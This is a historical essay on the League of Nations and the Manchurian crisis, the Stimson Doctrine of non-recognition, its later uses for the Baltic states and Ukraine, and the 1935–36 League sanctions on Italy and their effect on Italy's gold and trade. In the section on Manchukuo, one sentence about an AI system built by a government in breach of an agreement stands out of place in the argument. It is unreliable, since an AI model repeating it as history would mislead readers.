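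The Depression made all of these governments less willing to give up trade. Britain abandoned the gold standard on 21 September 1931, the day China appealed to the League, and its ministers had more urgent worries than Manchuria. Sanctions were still possible, though, and the slump may have made Japan more vulnerable to them. Sir Arthur Salter, who had run the League's economic section, urged Simon in February 1932 to threaten Japan with isolation. He thought Japan "more susceptible than almost any other" country to the loss of its foreign trade.

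### British naval weakness

If Japan had answered an embargo with force, Britain would have had to do most of the fighting. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five of Britain's. But Japan could keep its whole fleet close to home, while Britain had an empire to protect and an unfinished naval base at Singapore. Hong Kong and Britain's large investments in Shanghai were within easy reach of Japanese forces.

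In their review for 1932, the Chiefs of Staff called the position "about as bad as it could be". They warned that Britain's Far Eastern territories, the coast of India and a vast amount of shipping were open to attack. In March 1932 a separate government committee reported on economic sanctions against Japan. By then J. H. Thomas, the Dominions Secretary, was already arguing in Cabinet that Article 16 should be dropped altogether.

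The military chiefs' account of British naval weakness is probably the best explanation for Britain's refusal to consider full sanctions, although the chiefs were asking for money and so had reason to exaggerate. Only the American navy could have made up the difference, and Hoover had ruled that out.

### Treaty rights and the hope of help from Tokyo

Hugh Wilson recalled that no member of the Council knew about Japan's special rights in Manchuria when the crisis began. Once governments learned of them, many found the Japanese case more persuasive. In February 1932 Sir Victor Wellesley, a senior Foreign Office official, wrote a memorandum that the department's permanent head described as mostly a powerful statement of "a case for Japan".

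Japan made good use of European precedents. In August 1932 its foreign minister, Count Uchida, said that Japan had done only what other powers had done in similar circumstances, and its spokesmen later asked whether Britain would accept international control over Egypt. Britain had itself sent troops to Shanghai in 1927, up to 20,000 at one time, to protect its interests during Chinese disturbances. These comparisons were embarrassing, but Japan's rights covered only a leased territory and a railway zone, and by November 1931 its army had reached Tsitsihar, far beyond both. The Assembly accepted that Japan had real interests in Manchuria but still rejected the conquest.

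The other reason for patience was the hope that civilians in Tokyo would regain control of the army. On 30 September 1931 the *Manchester Guardian*, later a harsh critic of British policy, called for caution because nobody knew whether soldiers or politicians governed Japan. If the politicians did, foreign threats might discredit them.

Japan's government and its officers in Manchuria were split. EBSCO's *Japan Withdraws from the League of Nations* (2021) describes how the government tried to reach a compromise with the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek and ordered the Kwantung Army not to cause more trouble. The officers feared they would lose their conquests in such a deal, so they began to create a separate state in Manchuria. But the conquest was popular in Japan, opposition parties attacked the government as weak, and even the army's rival factions agreed that Manchuria should not go back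 to China.

The Japanese government fell in December 1931. The next prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, refused to recognise Manchukuo, and militarists murdered him in May 1932. His successor recognised it four months later. The hope that civilians would regain control may therefore explain the League's restraint in the autumn of 1931, but it cannot explain why there were no sanctions in 1933. Each month without a penalty also allowed the army to show the Japanese public that conquest was safe.

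### Why Japan left Shanghai

In Shanghai, where fighting broke out in late January 1932, Japan did withdraw its reinforcements after the two sides signed an armistice on 5 May. Since no one had imposed sanctions, this could suggest that diplomacy was enough when governments really tried.

The Western powers tried harder to stop the fighting in Shanghai than in Manchuria. Much of Shanghai's foreign business was in the International Settlement, a district that foreign residents governed and that several powers had troops to defend. In March 1932 the League Assembly noted that these powers were ready to help end the fighting and asked them to keep order, if necessary, in the area that Japan evacuated. Foreign diplomats were there to mediate, and their consuls sent the League reports during the fighting. In Manchuria the League had few witnesses and nobody to take over the territory if the Japanese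 left.

The Chinese also fought back at Shanghai for about a month, whereas their main forces in Manchuria had mostly retreated. The American journalist Walter Lippmann later thought that China's failure to resist was the main reason nobody stopped Japan. Resistance increases the invader's losses and gives outsiders more time to act and something to support.

But foreign threats did not drive Japan out of Shanghai. Britain was determined not to fight over the city. On 17 February Simon relayed to the Cabinet the view of British observers there that, for the safety of the Settlement, "it appeared better that the Japanese should succeed than the Chinese". The most important difference from Manchuria was probably that Japan wanted much less in Shanghai. It had gone there over a boycott and local clashes, and could leave without giving up a territorial ambition. Leaving Manchuria would have meant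 abandoning Manchukuo and defying the army that had created it, so the mediation that worked in Shanghai was unlikely to work there.

### Could the League have done more?

In 1933 Cecil wrote that some of the great powers had shown "poltroonery or worse". In his memoirs he complained that Simon would not even urge governments to recall their envoys from Tokyo. Decades later, Noel-Baker still argued that the League could have stopped Japan if Simon had given a lead and Stimson had helped.

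Thorne objects that such claims leave the difficult questions unanswered, above all what would have happened if Japan had resisted. He also found that Cecil had been much less sure of himself in private during the crisis than he was in public afterwards. In January 1932 Cecil told Austen Chamberlain, the former Foreign Secretary, that he had long believed an economic blockade "was impracticable except as a part of belligerent action". He had already told the British service chiefs in 1930 that a large country which had decided to risk a war would not mind breaking one more promise. In April 1932, however, he still thought an unofficial boycott might have been worth trying as a last resort.

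Both sides have a point, because they were often discussing different measures. A full blockade without American help would have risked a naval war that Britain was in no condition to fight, and the historians who rule it out are probably right. But members could have recalled their ambassadors, or stopped selling arms to Japan while continuing to supply China, without using a fleet. They could have done either in the autumn of 1931, when the government in Tokyo still wanted to restrain the army. It is hard to know whether this would have strengthened that government or brought it down sooner. By 1933 such measures would almost certainly have been too weak to sway an army that already held the whole region.

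Several people who had wanted action later changed their minds about what it required. Salter, who had recommended economic pressure in 1932, said in 1936 that sanctions of any kind were useless unless those imposing them were prepared to back them with armed force. In 1941 Cecil proposed changing Article 16 to oblige members to act only if their action was "reasonably likely to be successful". Under that rule, the Chiefs of Staff's review would have given Britain a respectable reason to do nothing about Manchuria.

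## Refusing to recognise conquests: the Stimson Doctrine

Non-recognition was the only lasting penalty that governments imposed on Japan over Manchuria. The United States announced this policy in January 1932, and the League adopted it two months later. It became known as the Stimson Doctrine, and governments still apply versions of it to territory taken by force.

### The notes of 7 January 1932

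Stimson sent identical notes to Japan and China four days after Japanese troops captured Chinchow. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign relations of the United States diplomatic papers, 1932. The Far East* prints the text. He wrote that the United States "cannot admit the legality of any situation de facto" in Manchuria. It did not intend to recognise any agreement between Japan and China that impaired American treaty rights in China, including those concerning China's independence, its territory and equal access for foreign trade. It also would not recognise any situation or treaty brought about by means that violated the Pact of Paris, the 1928 agreement in which most of the world's governments had renounced war and promised to settle disputes peacefully.

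The reference to the Pact extended the policy beyond defending American interests, to cases where the United States had no treaty rights to lose. It also avoided the argument over whether undeclared fighting counted as war, because the signatories had promised to use only "pacific means".

The notes committed the United States to very little. Stimson offered China no help, threatened Japan with no penalty and set no deadline. He told the Japanese ambassador that he did not dispute Japan's rights in Manchuria and did not wish to interfere in a settlement, as long as it respected American rights and the Pact. He also reminded the ambassador, who remembered it well, that Washington had sent a similar note in 1915, when Japan made its Twenty-One Demands on China. Japan had kept the long extension of its Manchurian lease that it won that year, so the ambassador had little reason to be alarmed.

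The note did have an immediate effect on China. When the American consul general in Nanking delivered it, the Chinese government was planning to break off relations with Japan and ask the League for economic sanctions under Article 16. According to the U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers* for 1932, the Chinese government put these plans on hold after studying the note. When China went back to the League at the end of January, it invoked Articles 10 and 15 instead.

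Stimson had hoped that the other signatories of the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, who had promised to respect China's independence, would send notes of their own, but they were cautious. Britain asked Japan only to confirm that it would keep Manchuria open to foreign trade. France agreed with the principle but sent no similar note, and the Dutch government thought one "inexpedient".

### Stimson, Hoover and economic pressure

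President Hoover and Stimson both supported non-recognition, but Hoover thought American pressure should go no further, while Stimson came to want to back it with something stronger. History Is Now Magazine's *The US Response to Aggression Against China in the 1930s* describes Hoover telling his Cabinet in October 1931 that nobody must be allowed to "deposit that baby in our lap". Stimson repeatedly raised the possibility of sanctions, but Hoover objected that they would hurt civilians and American exporters and could lead to war.

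Stimson was less bold with the League. When the Council met in Paris in November 1931, Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, went there to consult its members. The U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers* for 1931 summarises a telephone call on 19 November in which Stimson told Dawes to stay away from discussions of sanctions. Stimson thought the United States would probably not interfere with an embargo, but could itself do no more than denounce Japan and refuse to recognise treaties made under military force. He announced this policy of non-recognition seven weeks later.

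Stimson rang Dawes again the next day to make sure he had understood. If the League went on to impose sanctions, Stimson said, "We will offer absolutely no obstacles to that at all" (the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation*). If it did not, he might call a conference of the Nine-Power Treaty's signatories in Washington, but Dawes was not to tell anyone.

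The offer was useful because Britain had long feared a clash with American ships, but it would still have left American merchants free to trade with Japan.

When the government published these papers after the Second World War, the press found a more timid Stimson in them. *Stimson in 1931 opposed war with Japanese* (1946), a newspaper report, describes him calling economic sanctions a "step to war" and telling Dawes to keep a hand on the "coat collar" of Aristide Briand, the Council's president, so that the League did not move too fast. Stimson's positions are hard to fit into one consistent policy. He probably grew more willing to use pressure as Japan ignored each appeal, and he could hardly promise the League a boycott that his own President opposed.

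Historians have argued about what Hoover and Stimson each meant by the doctrine. *The Stimson Doctrine*, an article about Franklin Roosevelt's advisers, sets out Richard Current's view that the two men used the same word for different policies. Hoover wanted to support the peace with disarmament, which Stimson called "just a proposition from Alice in Wonderland". On this account, Stimson always wanted to withdraw diplomats or impose an embargo.

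The fighting at Shanghai made the disagreement more visible. On 23 February 1932 Stimson wrote a public letter to Senator William Borah, hinting that if Japan broke the Nine-Power Treaty, the United States might reconsider the limits it had accepted on its navy and Pacific bases. Americans were campaigning for a boycott of Japan, and League diplomats were watching with interest. But a friend of Hoover's told reporters that a boycott would get no support in the Cabinet and little in the Senate, according to Papers Past. In May, while Stimson was in Europe, his deputy William Castle gave speeches ruling out a boycott. The President's policy was now on public record, which made the hint in the Borah letter a much weaker threat to Japan.

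### The Assembly's resolution

Stimson had more success getting the League to adopt the principle. On 16 February the twelve Council members other than China and Japan appealed to Japan and declared that no change to a member's territory made in disregard of Article 10 ought to be recognised as valid. On 3 March Stimson telephoned Hugh Wilson to say he wanted the Assembly to take the same position. Simon and the League's Secretary-General, Sir Eric Drummond, promised their support the next day.

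The smaller states needed little persuading. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1932) reported that they were emphatic about the Covenant, while the great powers, which would have had to do most of the enforcing, were "much less vocal". On 11 March the Assembly declared it "incumbent upon the members of the League" not to recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by means contrary to the Covenant or the Pact of Paris. A New Zealand delegation's report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, records 44 votes in favour. China and Japan abstained, though the Chinese delegate explained that he was only waiting for instructions.

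Stimson's notes had announced what one government intended to do. The Assembly's resolution went further by declaring a duty for every League member, based on Article 10. This gave Article 10 its first practical consequence, which did not depend on the Council's advice. The Japanese had proclaimed Manchukuo ten days before the resolution, but the Assembly did not name Japan as the offender. It also adopted the principle "pending the steps which it may ultimately take", so at least some delegates may have expected stronger measures to follow.

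### What refusing recognition does

For most of history, a state that conquered territory and held it became its lawful owner. *The Stimson Note of January 7, 1932* (1932), an editorial comment published by the American Society of International Law, quotes the objection that denying this would separate the law from what states actually did. States that refuse recognition are trying to change the law despite that practice. The conqueror may run the territory, but other governments still treat the old sovereign as its legal owner.

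Governments that refuse to recognise a conquest do not exchange ambassadors with the new regime, make treaties with it or admit it to international organisations. Their courts may refuse to enforce its decrees, and the old government can keep its embassies and its money abroad. Lenders run the risk that the old government will return and refuse to repay what the conqueror borrowed. If the conqueror is later driven out, nobody has to transfer the territory back in law, because the conqueror never lawfully acquired it.

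In June 1933 a League committee worked out what non-recognition meant for Manchukuo. It advised governments to keep the regime out of international conventions and not to accept its passports, although they could stamp visas on a separate document. They could also replace their consuls in Manchuria without implying recognition, so ordinary business could go on.

Japan got most of what it wanted from Manchuria without recognition, because coal mines and railways work regardless of who legally owns them. An AI system that a government built in breach of an agreement would also work without recognition. Non-recognition sometimes made it harder for foreigners to protect their interests. When Manchukuo set up an oil monopoly in 1934 that squeezed out American and British companies, their governments complained to Japan, which answered that Manchukuo was an independent state and that they should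 take the matter up there.

But Japan did want recognition. In January 1936 its foreign minister told the British ambassador that he still hoped China would eventually recognise Manchukuo, according to the U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers* for that year. By recognising Manchukuo, China would have given up its claim to the occupied territory.

### Who recognised Manchukuo

For five years almost no state recognised Japan's conquest of Manchuria. Roosevelt endorsed Stimson's policy in January 1933, before he took office, although his advisers Raymond Moley and Rexford Tugwell argued against it. His administration later reaffirmed the policy. The states that did recognise the conquest were mostly friends of Japan or governments that wanted its friendship.

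| State | Recognised Manchukuo | Position in the League at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | September 1932 | Member |
| El Salvador | 1934 | Member |
| Italy | November 1937 | Member; gave notice two weeks later |
| Germany | 1938 | Had left |
| Poland | October 1938 | Member |
| Hungary | January 1939 | Member |

General Franco's government in Spain recognised Manchukuo in December 1937, while still fighting a civil war against the government that held Spain's seat in the League. Several of Germany's allies followed during the Second World War. The Soviet Union took a less formal route, selling Manchukuo its share of the railway across northern Manchuria in 1935 and promising Japan in 1941 to respect Manchukuo's territory.

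Britain, France and the United States never recognised Manchukuo. This was a fairly good record for a rule with no penalty, but circumstances helped. Japan had little to offer these governments in exchange for recognition, and from 1937 it was fighting a much larger war in China that threatened their interests directly.

### How Britain recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia

Germany recognised Italy's annexation of Ethiopia in October 1936, three months after the League had lifted its sanctions. In December, Britain recognised Italy as the de facto government of the areas it controlled, acknowledging that Italy was in charge there without accepting that it had a right to be. Britain still regarded Haile Selassie as the de jure, or lawful, sovereign.

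In the House of Commons on 2 March 1938, Philip Noel-Baker asked the Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, whether Britain still accepted the Assembly's 1932 declaration as a statement of its obligations. Chamberlain began by reminding Noel-Baker that he had asked a similar question in 1936 (Hansard's *League of Nations*). Six weeks later Britain signed an agreement with Italy. Chamberlain hoped to draw Mussolini away from Hitler, and Mussolini wanted his empire recognised.

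Britain first had to deal with the League, so in May 1938 Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, asked the Council to agree that each member could decide for itself whether to recognise Italy's conquest. Haile Selassie came to Geneva to oppose him. China, the Soviet Union, Bolivia and New Zealand also objected, but most members accepted Halifax's view. Members had claimed the same freedom over sanctions in 1921. Britain recognised the King of Italy as Emperor of Ethiopia in November, and France did much the same that autumn. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, Mexico and New Zealand were among the few that still refused.

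Haile Selassie lost a claim in the English courts because Britain recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia. He had sued Cable and Wireless for money it owed Ethiopia under a telegraph contract. In July 1938 a judge ruled in his favour because Britain still recognised him as the lawful sovereign. The company appealed, but before the court heard the appeal, Britain recognised the King of Italy as sovereign instead. The judges held that the right to collect the debt now belonged to Italy.

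### The Baltic states and Ukraine

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in August 1940. The United States had already condemned the takeover and frozen the three countries' assets. It kept treating their diplomats as the representatives of existing states, and funded them partly from the frozen assets. EBSCO's *Stimson Doctrine* treats this refusal to recognise the annexation, which lasted until the early 1990s, as one of the doctrine's main legacies.

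Some other states were less consistent. Sweden recognised the annexation. Britain refused to recognise it de jure, but in the late 1960s it used Baltic gold held in London to settle British claims against the Soviet Union, and had to replace the gold after the Baltic states regained independence.

The Baltic states became free through the Soviet Union's collapse and their own independence movements, not through the long refusal to recognise their annexation. Lithuania declared its independence restored in March 1990, but the United States did not resume diplomatic relations until September 1991. Non-recognition did make their independence easier to accept, because the three governments could claim to be restoring states that had never legally ceased to exist, and Western governments could agree without changing their position.

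The United States cited this precedent in 2018, when it declared that it would not recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea. The UN General Assembly had rejected the annexation in 2014 by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. In October 2022, after Russia claimed four more Ukrainian regions, the Assembly voted 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to call on states not to recognise the claim.

A draft peace plan that Washington put forward in November 2025 would have treated Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as de facto Russian. Ukraine refused to give up its legal claim, and European governments continued to reject changing borders by force. Going into 2026, non-recognition was still formal policy in both the United States and Europe, but the United States had shown that it was willing to bargain over part of it. In the case of Abyssinia, Britain moved from de facto recognition in 1936 to de jure recognition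 within two years.

### A substitute for action?

Critics of the doctrine argue that governments used it to look firm while doing nothing. American Foreign Relations' *Doctrines* calls it "a statement of pure principle" that threatened Japan with little more than public rebuke. China's decision to put off its appeal for sanctions is the best evidence that the notes did some harm, because they seem to have raised hopes of American help that Hoover did not intend to give.

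However, China would almost certainly not have got sanctions in January 1932 even without the doctrine, because Britain and Hoover both opposed them. The realistic alternative to non-recognition was probably to accept Manchukuo, sooner or later, as another successful conquest. The doctrine was useless for making Japan leave, but it had some success in stopping the conquest from becoming lawful and required almost no sacrifice.

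The doctrine also outlasted the Manchurian crisis. In August 1932 nineteen American republics told Bolivia and Paraguay, which were fighting over the Chaco region, that they would not recognise territory gained by force. The peace treaty of 1938 nonetheless gave Paraguay most of what it had conquered. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no territory acquired by force should be recognised as legal. Few governments would now claim land on the basis of conquest alone, and even Russia held referendums in the regions it annexed.

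Defenders of the doctrine have a weaker case when they claim that it keeps a later reversal possible. Manchuria returned to China because Japan lost the Second World War. Most governments, including Britain's, had recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, yet Haile Selassie was back in his capital by May 1941 with the help of British troops. Recognition evidently did not prevent the conquest from being reversed, though reversing it took force.

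The British agreement with Italy points to a more awkward problem, which is that withholding recognition makes it valuable to a conqueror and so gives other governments something to trade. Britain refused to recognise Italy's conquest for two and a half years, then gave up Ethiopia's legal claim in return for Italian goodwill, which lasted until Italy declared war on Britain in June 1940.

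## The sanctions on Italy and their effects

The League went much further against Italy than it had against Japan. Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and within sixteen days League members had drawn up five sets of measures, most of which about fifty governments accepted. Italy lost a good deal of trade and gold as a result, but its troops reached Addis Ababa before it ran out of money.

### The finding against Italy

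On 5 October the Council gave six of its members two days to decide whether Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. They hardly needed to investigate, because Italy itself had announced the war. Its High Commissioner in East Africa had proclaimed that he had ordered his troops across the Mareb, the frontier river, and official Italian telegrams described the bombing of Adwa.

Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs' *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936) reprints the six members' report. In one sentence, the members closed the loophole that had helped Japan by stating that Article 16 could apply without a formal declaration of war. They found that Italy had ignored the waiting period in Article 12, since it had attacked before the Council had a draft report on the dispute.

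Italy's delegate, Baron Aloisi, asked for one more day to consult Rome. The Council's president refused, and every other member endorsed the finding that day. The Assembly endorsed it on 10 October. The Canadian volume lists Austria and Hungary as dissenting along with Italy, rather than abstaining. On 11 October, Albania told the Assembly that it could not join in sanctions against an ally so important to its economy.

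The Assembly then recommended that members set up a Co-ordination Committee, with a delegate from every member except Italy and Ethiopia. A smaller group, the Committee of Eighteen, did much of the detailed work. Since 1921 each member had been free to judge for itself whether Article 16 applied, so neither committee could give orders. The Co-ordination Committee issued "proposals", which governments then had to turn into national law. Canada did this under a 1919 act passed to carry out the peace treaties. A Canadian exporter who could not prove that banned goods had stayed out of Italy risked a penalty of three times their value.

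### The five proposals

| Proposal, with date of adoption | What governments were to do | Governments accepting by end of January 1936 | Governments applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (11 October) | Stop arms exports to Italy and allow them to Ethiopia | 52 | 50 |
| II (14 October) | Stop loans and credit to Italy | 52 | 48 |
| III (19 October) | Stop buying Italian goods | 50 | 44 |
| IV (19 October) | Stop selling Italy certain raw materials and transport animals | 51 | 47 |
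| V (19 October) | Help one another with lost trade | 46 | Not counted |

The arms ban covered weapons from revolvers to warships, as well as aircraft engines and mustard gas. It did little harm to Italy, which made its own weapons. Governments that had been blocking arms shipments to Ethiopia were now supposed to allow them, but Ethiopia's delegate had just told the Council that his country had no financial resources.

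Proposal II banned loans, bank credit and share issues for the Italian government and for any company or person in Italian territory. Lenders also had to stop paying out money they had already agreed to lend. The committee made an exception for payments to religious institutions and for humanitarian purposes.

Proposal III, the most ambitious, called on governments to refuse all Italian goods except gold and silver, even those already under contract. One gap was that goods no longer counted as Italian if a manufacturer in another country had added at least a quarter of their final value. A Swiss firm could therefore buy £75 worth of Italian cloth, finish it and sell it for £100 as a Swiss product. In early 1936 the committee's experts advised that a threshold of 50 per cent would be easier for customs officers to enforce.

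Proposal IV banned the export to Italy of a short list of goods: horses, mules, camels and other transport animals, rubber, tin, aluminium and its ores, iron ore, scrap iron, and several metals used in alloys, such as chromium, nickel and tungsten. League members were the main exporters of these goods, so Italy could not easily buy them elsewhere. The list left out steel, pig iron, copper, cotton, coal and oil. In November the Committee of Eighteen proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel, but governments never put this into force.

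This was a sensible way to choose, since banning goods that outsiders could supply would mostly have moved the trade to them. But it had some strange results. TWL Ethiopia quotes Winston Churchill's complaint that members had banned the export of aluminium to Italy, when aluminium was almost the only metal Italy produced in surplus. Members also refused to sell Italy iron ore but could still sell it steel. Churchill thought these were "such half-hearted sanctions as the aggressor would tolerate".

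Under Proposal V, governments were to replace Italian imports with goods from other participating countries and help countries that had lost Italian customers find new ones. The Romanian foreign minister, Nicolae Titulescu, wanted to penalise Austria and Hungary for refusing to take part. Papers Past's *Embargo on Key Products to Italy* reports that the Committee of Eighteen told both countries not to profit from the sanctions, but dropped a plan to buy less from countries outside the League that profited from them.

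Governments were supposed to apply the arms ban at once and the credit ban by the end of October. The two trade bans began on 18 November, more than six weeks after the invasion. That was quick for about fifty governments acting together, several of which needed new laws, but the delay gave Italy time to prepare.

### The plan to drain Italy's gold

Italy had to import most of its coal, oil and industrial metals and pay for them in gold or foreign currency. It normally earned some of this money by exporting. If other countries refused its goods and nobody would lend to it, Italy would have to pay for every foreign purchase from the Bank of Italy's reserves. Once these ran out, it would have to do without most of what it bought abroad, including supplies for the war.

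The plan did not require members to stop selling to Italy. The more Italy spent, the sooner it would run out of money. Proposal III probably exempted gold because a country that accepted Italian gold was helping to empty the Bank of Italy.

Italy's credit suffered. In December 1935 it tried to buy a large quantity of oil from Romania, offering to pay a third in gold, a third in goods and the rest after the war. Papers Past's *In Sore Straits* reports that Romania insisted on cash. In the week ending 20 December the Bank of France's gold stock rose by more than £5 million, mostly from Italy. French opposition newspapers predicted that Italy's financial difficulties would soon force it to end the war.

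### The members that stayed out

Four League members (Albania, Austria, Hungary and Paraguay) accepted none of the proposals. The first three were close to Italy or dependent on it. Paraguay had given notice in February 1935, while still fighting Bolivia over the Chaco, that it was leaving the League.

Switzerland applied the bans on arms, credit and exports but not the ban on Italian goods. That left a more serious gap in the sanctions than Albania or Paraguay did. Italy's main land neighbours were France, Switzerland, Austria and Yugoslavia, and both Switzerland and Austria were still free to buy Italian goods. Canada's import rules allowed customs officers to demand certificates of origin for goods from Switzerland, Austria, Hungary, Albania and Germany, in case Italian goods were coming through those countries.

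Several Latin American governments accepted the proposals but were slow to apply them. At the end of January 1936 Argentina and Uruguay were still waiting for their parliaments to approve the import ban, Venezuela was considering it, and Peru was about to apply it only to goods that left Italy after 20 February. The sanctions did not yet cover Morocco, because France and Spain were still negotiating how to apply them there. Trade figures suggested that Italy had made little use of this gap, since Morocco was buying hardly any more from it than before.

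Germany and the United States, which were outside the League, mattered far more than most of these countries. Time reported that Italy looked first to Germany for war materials, which would have to come through Switzerland or Austria. The League had asked non-members for their views, but only the United States had replied by the end of October 1935, according to *Nations and Sanctions* (Papers Past).

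Austria and Hungary profited from staying out of the sanctions. In May 1936 Papers Past's *Sanctions Policy* reported figures from Geneva showing that Austria's exports to Italy had risen from about $800,000 to $1 million, and Hungary's to about $950,000. These amounts were too small to replace all of Italy's lost trade. But Yugoslavia, which had joined the sanctions, had almost stopped trading with Italy, and Yugoslavs could reasonably have doubted that Proposal V was helping them.

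### How long could the gold last?

Italy's reserves were shrinking long before the war. They fell from 12,500 million lire in 1927 to less than 6,000 million in 1934, according to The Economist's *Italy. Foreign investments and the gold reserves* (1935). In July 1935 the government suspended the rule that the Bank of Italy must hold gold worth at least 40 per cent of its banknotes and other short-term debts. The last published ratio was 41.55 per cent, according to The Economist's *Italy* (1935), so the Bank was already close to the minimum.

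On 20 October 1935 the government banned the publication of economic statistics, but the Bank's governor released some in his annual report the following spring. According to his figures, reprinted in The Economist's *Italy. Dwindling gold reserves* (1936), the Bank held gold and foreign assets worth 5,883 million lire at the end of 1934, 4,644 million at the end of September 1935, and 3,395 million at the end of December.

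In the last three months of 1935, the Bank therefore lost 1,249 million lire, or about 416 million a month, three times the monthly loss in the first nine months of the year. At that rate, the remaining 3,395 million lire would have lasted about eight months, until early September 1936. That is eleven months after the start of the war, so "about a year" is a fair estimate of how long Italy could have gone on paying.

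The estimate depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the losses would continue at the rate of late 1935, which was unusually high. The other is that the Bank had no other money to draw on, but the state held a separate reserve of donated gold and foreign investments that it had forced Italians to sell to it. The governor did not disclose its size. The Economist inferred from his description that it was worth several thousand million lire. Taking "several" to mean only two, the possibilities look like this:

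| Reserves at end of 1935 (million lire) | Loss per month (million lire) | Time until exhaustion | Reserves gone by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,395 | 416 (October–December 1935) | 8 months | September 1936 |
| 3,395 | 207 (average for 1935) | 16 months | May 1937 |
| 5,395, including the special reserve | 416 | 13 months | End of January 1937 |
| 5,395, including the special reserve | 207 | 26 months | Early 1938 |

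Italian troops entered Addis Ababa in May 1936, so even on the least favourable assumptions Italy had about four months to spare.

It is also hard to know how much of the loss the sanctions caused. TWL Ethiopia reports that the Bank's gold had fallen to 3,900 million lire by 20 October, about 350 million less than at the end of September. The Bank lost roughly 17 million a day in that period, while other countries were still accepting Italian goods, and about 12 million a day over the rest of the year. The Evening Post's *Bank of Italy* (1935) reports that its reserves fell by £3.5 million, to £73.2 million, in the first ten days of October. Italy was paying for a war and building up stocks, and foreigners who expected sanctions had good reason to ask for their money early. The sanctions probably did more to prevent the reserves from recovering than to start their decline.

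The losses then slowed. By August 1936, a month after the League lifted sanctions, the Bank's gold had fallen to 2,200 million lire. It had lost a little over 100 million a month since December, about a quarter of the rate in late 1935. Some of this slowdown may not have been real, if the state was paying foreign suppliers from its special reserve. But Italy was also importing much less.

The government devalued the lira in October 1936, so reserves stated in lire after that date look larger than they were. In February 1937 the Bank reported 4,021 million lire in gold and foreign currency, more than at the end of 1935. The Spectator's *Italy's Gold Reserves* (1937) values these reserves at £43 million. At the start of the war they had been worth nearly £77 million.

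### What happened to Italy's trade

Italy had stopped publishing trade figures, so the League had to work them out from other countries' records. Its experts sent a questionnaire to every government on the Co-ordination Committee and warned that the answers would show only general tendencies. The League published the first results on 15 April 1936, less than a month before the war ended. Governments had therefore applied the sanctions for almost five months with little idea of how well they were working.

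Newspapers disagreed about what the figures meant. In April a British official news service reported a growing impression of the "potential strength of concerted economic action" and suggested that the League's critics might have to recant (Papers Past's *More Acute*). The May report in *Sanctions Policy* concluded that the sanctions had failed to hurt Italy and had mainly damaged British trade. Both views had some basis, because Italy's exports had fallen sharply but it could still pay for what it needed.

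British exports to Italy fell by 92 per cent, from £6,181,000 between December 1934 and June 1935 to £482,000 in the same months a year later. Walter Runciman, the President of the Board of Trade, gave these figures to the Commons (Hansard (1936)), but would not blame sanctions for the whole decline. Italy had been restricting imports and having trouble paying for them before the sanctions began.

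British coal sales to Italy support Runciman's point. They fell from 420,373 tons in December 1934 to 19,098 tons in December 1935, according to the Evening Post's *Effect of Sanctions* (1936), even though no League measure prohibited them. The Italian government could choose its foreign suppliers, and it had little reason to spend its gold on coal from a country that was refusing Italian goods.

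### Italy's counter-measures

Italy was well prepared to control its trade. It had introduced import licences, quotas and foreign currency controls in 1934, after its exports shrank during the Depression. It could therefore use an existing system to ration imports, give priority to the war and retaliate against countries that applied sanctions.

*1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, by the economic historian Ristuccia, reports that Italy imported 11.8 million tonnes of coal in 1934, 13.5 million in 1935 and 8.7 million in 1936. Some of the extra coal in 1935 was probably for stockpiling. The sanctions were in force for only about half of 1936, so they cannot explain the whole fall in imports that year. Italian mines increased their output from about 1 million tonnes in 1935 to 1.6 million in 1936, but this replaced only a small part of the lost imports, and the total supply fell by 29 per cent.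 German coal helped Italy cope with the shortage, and Ristuccia thinks Italian industry could have survived even a League ban on coal as long as Germany kept supplying it.

Italy also built up its oil stocks. The League's experts estimated that it bought about 3.8 million tons in 1935 and stored roughly 300,000 of them. On 24 October 1935 the government gave the state a monopoly on importing and distributing oil products. It raised fuel taxes twice that month, so that Italians would use less oil and the country would spend less gold on it.

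The official price index for oil products, which took 1928 as 100, rose from 85.1 in June 1935 to 120.3 in November. Ristuccia describes this as an increase of more than 50 per cent, but the rise in his monthly figures is 41 per cent. The index stayed between 120 and 130 until July 1936, when the government cut the tax, and had fallen to about 101 by October. Ristuccia attributes the first rise to fear of an oil embargo. He thinks the government then deliberately kept prices high to discourage driving. The index is therefore poor evidence that Italy was running short of oil.

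Italians also had to sell their foreign investments to the Treasury, and companies had to put profits above a set limit into state securities. The government seems to have replaced silver coins with banknotes. The governor's figures list 1,634 million lire of silver coins in circulation in September 1935 and none in December, while state banknotes rose by about the same amount. Time reported that Mussolini froze the Italian accounts of London banks, made gold a state monopoly and signed a trade agreement with Hungary to secure food supplies.

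### Did the sanctions rally Italians to Mussolini?

On 18 December 1935, exactly a month after the trade bans began, the regime held a national day on which women gave their wedding rings to the state. It called the day the Giornata della fede, a pun on *fede*, which means both "faith" and "wedding ring". Queen Elena led the campaign. Donors received steel rings in exchange, as the University of Oslo's *Medal, Gold to the Fatherland 'Aurum pro ferro'* describes. The state collected about 250,000 rings in Rome and 180,000 in Milan. In Venice, men handed over their war medals.

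The whole campaign brought in 33,600 kilograms of gold. At the lira's official value, that weight of pure gold was worth about 425 million lire, roughly what the Bank of Italy was losing each month at the end of 1935. Jewellery is rarely pure, so the real figure was lower. Covering about a month's losses might have been useful, but the campaign was probably more valuable as propaganda. It presented a dispute about Ethiopia, which few Italians had ever seen, as a foreign attack on their households.

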